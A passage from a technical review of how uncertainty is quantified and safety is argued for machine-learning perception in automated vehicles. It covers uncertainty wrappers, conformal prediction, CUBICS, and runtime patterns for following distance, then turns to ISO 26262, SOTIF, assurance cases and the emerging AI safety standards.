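Kläs and Sembach call the wrapper's estimates "case-individual". The wrapper chooses an estimate for each case, but that estimate is calculated for the whole group of cases in the same leaf. A bound of 2 percent means that at most 2 percent of outputs in that leaf are wrong in the long run, at the stated confidence level and provided that the calibration data are representative. If one sign in fifty in the leaf were half covered by ivy and the network missed it every time, the wrapper would still report 2 percent for that sign.

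More splitting cannot remove this limit. A camera almost never takes the same picture twice, so no test can measure an error rate for one exact image. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) proved a general result of this kind for methods that predict a range of values, in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference*. Without further assumptions about the data, a method that kept its guarantee for every individual input would have to return ranges of infinite average length. Developers can go further by assuming, for instance, that error rates change only gradually with distance, but then the guarantee depends on that assumption.

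Conformal prediction, the best-known method with a statistical guarantee, has the same limit. It returns a set of answers instead of one. Developers take fresh cases, measure how badly the correct answer fits the model's output in each, and choose a threshold that, say, 99 percent of them stay below. For a new image, the method returns every answer that stays below the threshold, which for a blurred speed limit might be 30 and 80. The guarantee, as ANITI (2024), a research institute in Toulouse, writes it in its slides, is

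P(correct answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − *α*

where *α* is the risk the user accepts, here 1 percent. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) presents this as the remedy for uncertainty models that are themselves learned and may be as unreliable as the model they are meant to check.

This probability is again an average over all inputs. If 5 percent of cases are rainy, sets that contain the right answer in 99.5 percent of clear cases and 89.5 percent of rainy ones would meet a 99 percent target.

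*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods and combined them. The wrapper gave the most reliable uncertainty for single answers, a task conformal prediction was not designed for. For sets of possible answers, the combination best adapted to the difficulty of the case and best kept the promised coverage under particular conditions. The choice depends on what the car can do with the output. A set works well when one cautious action is safe for every answer in it, such as driving at 30 when the limit is either 30 or 80. A car that has to act on a single answer needs the probability that this answer is wrong.

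### CUBICS, a Bayesian route to the same goal

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), a separate team at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems and the Technical University of Munich, also want estimates for each situation. In *CUBICS*, engineers define the situations in advance by combining conditions such as weather and time of day. The method starts with a prior belief for each situation and updates it with observed successes and failures, including during operation. If the car calculates an 80 percent probability of rain, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure for rain and 0.2 for dry weather.

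With a neutral prior, *d* detections in *n* cases give an estimated detection rate of (*d* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the rule that gives Littlewood and Strigini's figure of 11/12. CUBICS also reports 2/(*n* + 2), which measures how much the estimate still lacks evidence.

The team tested the method on a detector trained on a large set of American driving images. Across all conditions, the detector found 65.3 percent of the people in the images. On clear days it found 2,758 of 4,242, which gives an estimate of 65.0 percent and a lack-of-evidence score of 0.0005. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 of 22, which gives an estimate of 25 percent and a score of 0.083. The overall figure shows neither the poor result in fog nor how little data that result is based on.

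Changing the prior from pessimistic to optimistic moved the foggy estimate from 21.7 to 28.3 percent and left the clear-day estimate almost unchanged. Mislabelled conditions did more harm, because even a small share of clear-day results wrongly assigned to foggy dawn made the detector look noticeably better in fog. The wrapper has the same weakness, since its rain sensor can be wrong.

At a confidence level of 0.9999, a binomial bound like the wrapper's would put the miss rate at no more than 38 percent on clear days and 98 percent at foggy dawn. CUBICS estimates a 75 percent miss rate at foggy dawn. That estimate can help decide where to collect more data, but a safety argument that needs an upper bound would have to assume the detector misses almost everyone in those conditions. Both calculations count each person as an independent case, even when several appear in one picture.

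CUBICS does not avoid the shortage of data either. Herd and colleagues note that the number of situations multiplies with every added condition, so a realistic list would include many situations with almost no data. CUBICS also never discounts old observations, which may make its estimates overconfident once the detector's performance has changed.

### What the car does with the estimate

An estimate improves safety only if something responds to it. Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, describe four ways to build that response, using the example of a vehicle that follows another at a safe distance:

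safe distance = follower's stopping distance − leader's braking distance

The leader's braking distance depends on the grip of its tyres. At 70 km/h, with grip as the only limit, a vehicle needs about 24 metres to stop on dry asphalt (a friction coefficient of 0.8) and 17.5 metres at the highest friction the team considers possible (1.1). Always assuming 1.1 is safe, but it makes the follower keep more than six metres of extra distance on a normal dry road. A learned component could estimate the friction instead. The dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, because the leader may then stop in a shorter distance than the follower expects.

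An *uncertainty supervisor* accepts the estimate if its uncertainty is below a fixed limit and otherwise uses the worst case, 1.1. A *safety margin selector* receives the uncertainty for every possible friction value and chooses the lowest value that is safe enough. Each also has an adaptive version, in which the limit depends on the situation, such as whether a driver is supervising.

The team simulated all four at speeds of 60 to 80 km/h. The acceptable uncertainty was one in 100,000 with a supervising driver and one in a million without one. The table shows the average distance required.

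| Method | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Always the worst case | 14.7 m | 33.4 m |
| Estimate with one fixed uncertainty | 13.7 m | 32.4 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.6 m | 31.3 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.3 m | 31.0 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.6 m | 29.3 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.4 m | 29.0 m |

The best method reduces the distance by about 4.3 metres in both columns, which is 29 percent of the shorter distance and 13 percent of the longer one. A fixed uncertainty reduces it by only about one metre, so the simulation supports the view that situation-aware estimates improve performance.

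But the researchers did not use a real network. They assumed that friction errors follow a normal distribution whose spread is known for each kind of weather, and they calculated the one-in-a-million probabilities from that distribution. To demonstrate such a probability by testing, developers would need the 9.2 million error-free cases calculated earlier for each group of conditions. The lowest bound in the traffic-sign study was 0.72 percent, about 7,000 times too high. With bounds like that, a supervisor would reject every estimate and the car would always keep the worst-case distance.

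ISO 26262 assigns each hazard a required level of rigour, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which depends partly on how often the dangerous situation occurs. With adaptive limits, a manufacturer could divide driving into so many narrow situations that each looks rare and gets a lenient requirement. Groß and colleagues cite a clause of the standard that forbids this, under which the level of detail must not cause "an inappropriate lowering of the ASIL". Inside the wrapper, excessive splitting leaves each group with less data, which raises its bound. Splitting the requirements has no such built-in deterrent, so a reviewer has to check for it. In the simulation, adaptive limits saved only about 0.3 metres.

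## ISO 26262, SOTIF and other ways of arguing safety

### What ISO 26262 requires of software

A carmaker who can show that a component misses at most 2 stop signs in 1,000 still has to satisfy ISO 26262, whose rules for software prescribe how to develop it and do not require such a figure. How strongly the standard recommends each method depends on the hazard's integrity level, from A (lowest) to D (highest). This level reflects how often the situation arises, how well the driver could still control it, and how severe the harm could be.

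Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, counted 83 such methods, from naming conventions to tests that run every branch of the code. The principle behind them is that enough rigour reduces the risk from software faults to an acceptable level, so nobody has to measure the error rate.

Many of these methods, such as requirements-based testing, presuppose a specification. Engineers are supposed to refine the safety requirements into a description of each software unit, write the unit, and check it against the description. A set of training images cannot replace the specification, because a specification also covers inputs that nobody has tried. Other methods, such as a colleague's walk-through of the code, need an implementation that people can read.

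Salay and Czarnecki calculated what share of the standard's verification and testing methods still apply when one of these conditions fails, counting highly recommended methods double. If the software is readable but has no specification, about half of each still apply. If it has a specification but is unreadable, 97 percent of the testing methods still apply, but only 26 percent of the verification methods, which include inspections and code analysis. A network that recognizes traffic signs has neither a complete specification nor a readable structure. Salay and Czarnecki did not calculate the shares for that combination, but neither share can be higher than when only one condition fails, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods apply.

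Kläs's approach departs furthest from ISO 26262 in how it treats failed tests. Salay and Czarnecki point out that under the standard, every failure in a software test is serious at every integrity level, because programmers can remove any error they know about. The standard allows a small remaining failure rate only for hardware. In the stop-sign calculation, a component can miss 148 of 100,000 known stop signs and still pass.

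Salay and Czarnecki propose amending the standard while keeping its logic. They add a rule that developers may use machine learning only where conventional programming is inadequate. For instance, radar and conventional software can detect "obstacles within 10 metres", but not "pedestrians within 10 metres". Where machine learning is needed, developers write down whatever requirements they can, such as that an object more than eight feet tall is almost certainly not a pedestrian, or that moving a pedestrian to another part of the image should not change the answer. They also have to specify the data and quantify the uncertainty in them. These changes bring the standard closer to Kläs's position, but they don't require a bound on the error of each output.

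Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, noted that developers have only a statistical guarantee for their estimate of a learned component's error rate. They doubted that better training data alone could make that rate low enough for the higher integrity levels, and recommended backups such as a second recogniser trained on different data.

In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Kläs (2022) think that simply adding tables of machine learning methods to the safety standards would hardly work. The standards never state how effective their software methods are, so nobody can show that a new method for neural networks is as effective as an existing one for conventional code. The highest integrity level of IEC 61508, the general standard behind ISO 26262, also allows a safety function to fail only once in 10,000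 to 100,000 demands, while learned classifiers typically err once in 10 to 1,000 cases.

That comparison is rough, because the target covers dangerous failures of a whole safety function, while the error rate includes every mistake by one component. The point about effectiveness is stronger, but it applies equally to conventional software, where nobody knows how many failures a naming convention prevents.

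### What SOTIF adds

A network that misses a stop sign because the sun is low is doing what its training made it do, so the miss is not a malfunction. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the SOTIF standard, covers such cases as "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification or parts of the system that perform too poorly for the task. The low sun is a *triggering condition*, a circumstance in which the insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour.

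Engineers who follow SOTIF look for triggering conditions and set criteria for how much risk may remain. They sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. For known hazardous scenarios, they improve the function or restrict its use. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios with methods such as long test drives until they have good reason to believe the remaining risk is acceptable.

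Kläs and his co-authors compare the target application scope with the car industry's operational design domain, the conditions for which a driving function is built. Adler and Kläs say that SOTIF exists because ISO 26262 does not sufficiently address functions that need high situational awareness. They warned that the SOTIF edition of the time might not be enough for highly automated cars. The introduction to the newer ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles (ISO, 2024) describes SOTIF's 2022 edition as applicable to all levels from driver assistance to full automation.

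The other similarities in this table follow from the definitions and go beyond what Adler and Kläs wrote about SOTIF.

| Kläs's scheme | Nearest idea in SOTIF | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Errors from model fit or poor input quality | Functional insufficiency | SOTIF also covers gaps in the specification of the whole vehicle |
| Quality factor, such as rain | Triggering condition | The wrapper measures the factor during the drive and adjusts its bound |
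| At most 2 misses in 1,000, at a confidence level of 0.9999 | Acceptance criterion | SOTIF's criterion concerns the risk from the vehicle, not the outputs of one component |
| Use outside the scope, counted as failure | Unknown hazardous scenario | An unknown scenario can also lie inside the scope |

The difference in the last row matters most. Suppose nobody has thought of stop signs half covered by ivy. If they are common enough, a representative sample of German stop signs will still include some, so Kläs's bound will reflect their effect on the miss rate. A SOTIF engineer has to discover the ivy first, but can then fix the problem. The bound shows how often the component fails but gives little help with repairs. A defect that affects one sign in 100,000 also barely changes the bound, although the car may fail at that sign every day.

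SOTIF also covers foreseeable misuse, which Kläs's scheme does not include. Salay and colleagues describe drivers who stop watching the steering because they think the assistance system is smarter than it is. Even a correct bound on the network's errors does not measure whether the driver will be ready to take over.

Neither standard settles when a learned component is good enough. Salay and Czarnecki noted that the SOTIF draft dealt with performance limits at the vehicle level and gave no requirements for developing the software. ISO has had the published SOTIF standard marked for revision since October 2025.

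### The two-branch assurance case

Adler and Kläs propose an assurance case instead of longer tables of methods. The developers first argue that conventional software could hardly do the job, and that they have limited the consequences of the model's failures as far as reasonably practicable, for example with plausibility checks. They then argue about the model in the two branches mentioned earlier, one to show that it meets the numerical target and the other to show that critical failures are kept as rare as reasonably practicable (the ALARP rule).

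ALARP is not enough on its own, because the best available component may still be bad. Kläs and his co-authors give the example of a leading traffic-sign recogniser that misreads one stop sign in 200. Its developers may have done everything reasonable, but a car relying on it would regularly ignore other drivers' right of way.

But whether missing one sign in 200 is too many depends on the rest of the car. If the car also had a digital map that independently missed one sign in 50, the two together would miss only one in 10,000. Someone therefore has to derive the component's target from the car's design before using the one-in-200 figure to rule anything out.

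A target is not enough alone either, since a team that has met it has no reason to go further. The team could leave out a cheap measure that would halve the miss rate. Under ALARP, it has to take that measure, and it has to do more as the technology improves. Kläs and his co-authors prefer this to a fixed list of methods, which would soon be out of date.

They consider several sources for the target:

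- *Minimum endogenous mortality* means that a technical system must not add significantly to the risk of death people already face. It leads to very low permitted failure rates, which a learned component may be unable to meet.
- *Globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good") requires a new system to be as safe as comparable existing ones. For many functions that use machine learning, no comparable technical system exists.
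- A *positive risk balance* compares the new system with the present situation, including its human drivers. Automated cars would have to cause fewer crashes on average than people do. This can permit a higher failure rate than the mortality criterion.

The choice between these is a judgement about acceptable risk that test results cannot settle. Kläs and his co-authors also do not say how to derive a limit for the component from a target for the vehicle. In their example, a driverless forklift has to recognise whether a person is giving way to it, and it may wrongly see such a signal in at most "one of N cases", but they give no value for N.

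The two branches use different evidence. Choices made while building and analysing the model support the ALARP claim. For example, developers searching for better training settings should continue as long as the model improves with reasonable effort. Only the test on fresh data can support the numerical claim, and its results must not guide further changes to the model. Specification and operation matter to both branches.

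Kläs and his co-authors expect objections to each branch. A critic could object to the ALARP claim because too little is known about which safety measures work and how best to combine them, and to the target because there is too little practical experience and data. They would answer the second objection by collecting data in operation and using it to strengthen the argument. Adler and Kläs would attach *safety performance indicators* to individual claims. These are measurements that show whether a claim or assumption still holds on the road. If the argument assumes that cars rarely leave Germany, an indicator would track how often they do.

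How much field data help depends on the target. If 100 cars each pass ten stop signs a day, they collect the 4,600 cases needed for a target of 0.002 in less than five days, but the 9.2 million needed for one in a million would take about 25 years. Both figures assume that the cases are independent and include no misses, and the cars need another way to detect missed signs. Field data also arrive only after release, so they can't justify putting the first cars on the road, though they can be used to correct the safety argument later.

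Adler and Kläs discussed their proposal with industry, German accident insurers and standards experts, and report several practical problems. Two auditors may judge the same assurance case differently. Few people know both safety engineering and data science well. Suppliers may not want to reveal the details that a reviewer needs to find flaws in the argument. Working through a checklist can also be faster and cheaper than building an assurance case. These problems affect all assurance cases, and a numerical target removes only some of the disagreement.

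### What makes the evidence sufficient?

Few critics have addressed Kläs's scheme directly. People who argue safety in other ways make the general case against relying on a single number.

The best-known alternative is AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. It covers development from the system's safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment, and provides an argument pattern for each stage. With a full argument rather than a single number, a reviewer can check whether the number measures the right thing. For example, a bound of 2 misses in 1,000 does not make the car safe if the component recognises the sign too late for the car to stop.

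In an article for KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, Adler and Kläs reply that AMLAS does not define what "sufficiently safe" means for an AI system. They are right that a well-organised argument needs an acceptance criterion, but this makes their scheme more a supplement to AMLAS than a rival. They were themselves examining whether their two branches could be one way to fill in the AMLAS patterns.

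Other researchers start from the known weaknesses of neural networks. Schwalbe and colleagues proposed in 2020 that developers show they have dealt with four of these: opacity, poor performance, faulty internal logic and instability. This can uncover defects in a network that scores well on tests. For example, a network may recognise stop signs by the junctions behind them and pass every test in which the two appear together. Salay and Czarnecki would therefore require developers to check why a network passed a test as well as whether it passed.

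Kläs and his co-authors object that nobody can show such a list to be complete. They also object that the checks lack a threshold. For example, no evidence shows what level of neuron coverage, a popular measure of the share of a network's neurons that the tests have activated, makes a network safe for a given use. A statistical test does not need a complete list, because any weakness that causes errors under representative conditions raises the measured error rate. But it cannot reveal the network's reliance on junctions if the test images share the peculiarity of the training images. Weakness-based checks are most useful in that case, and the ALARP branch can include them.

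Simon Burton, a safety researcher, has worked on both kinds of argument. In 2018 he, Gauerhof and Munk proposed that developers argue from the causes of functional insufficiencies, such as an incomplete specification. In 2023 he and Benjamin Herd, a co-author of CUBICS, examined uncertainty about the safety argument itself. The argument's stated context may be wrong, its evidence may be weak, or its conclusion may not follow from the evidence. Burton and Herd concluded that a robust argument needs qualitative reasoning as well as quantitative evidence, and that developers have to keep revising it after deployment.

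This is the most serious objection to relying on the number alone, because the confidence level covers only bad luck in sampling, and the chance that the test images were unrepresentative may be far greater than one in 10,000. Kläs addresses that possibility in a separate, qualitative argument about the data. He and Burton therefore agree on combining numbers with reasoning, but differ on how much weight to give the final figure.

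Attempts to quantify the remaining doubt as well have not worked so far. Adler and Kläs cite a review of techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments, which found "no plausible justification" for relying on any of them when deciding whether to deploy critical systems. This criticism does not apply to Kläs's test result, because that comes from counted errors, but it does apply to the expert estimate of how often the car leaves its scope.

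### What the newer standards require

None of the standards documents published so far appears to require carmakers to attach a quantified uncertainty to each output of a network. The most relevant for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, which extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems and SOTIF to cover their insufficiencies. ISO explains in the introduction that applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk, so each project needs its own assurance argument.

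The final draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) has a clause on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments and another on deriving safety requirements "to manage uncertainty". An informative annex, which sets no requirements, covers techniques for quantifying uncertainty. Another annex shows how to examine the assumptions, inferences and evidence of an assurance argument one by one, which is close to Burton and Herd's concern.

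ISO began work on a full standard in October 2026. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) is meant to define the terms, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) is meant to set general requirements for every kind of AI. DIN also lists a planned technical report, begun in June 2026, on methods and metrics for evaluating AI safety in road vehicles. A method for testing against a numerical target would fit in that report.

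ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers other industries. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It discusses the missing specification and the design of AI systems with statistical evaluation, but as a technical report it contains no binding requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain some. DIN's summary of the successor's first part mentions risk factors, methods and architectures, but not uncertainty. The comment period for a draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* (2026), closed in April 2026.

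Kläs's ideas are easiest to recognise in DIN SPEC 92005, a guideline he helped to write. Its chapter of requirements and recommendations has headings such as "Situation awareness", "Statistical confidence" and "Overconfidence", and one of its two worked examples is an uncertainty wrapper for traffic signs. Like every DIN SPEC, it is voluntary, and it helps developers who have decided to quantify uncertainty.

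ISO/IEC TS 25223, an international document with a similar outline, is in preparation. The reason given in the proposal, which the British standards body BSI put out for comment, is that existing AI standards, including TR 5469, do not cover uncertainty quantification in detail. The document is meant to contain both guidance and requirements. ISO/IEC registered the project in August 2024, and it was still at that first stage in May 2026.
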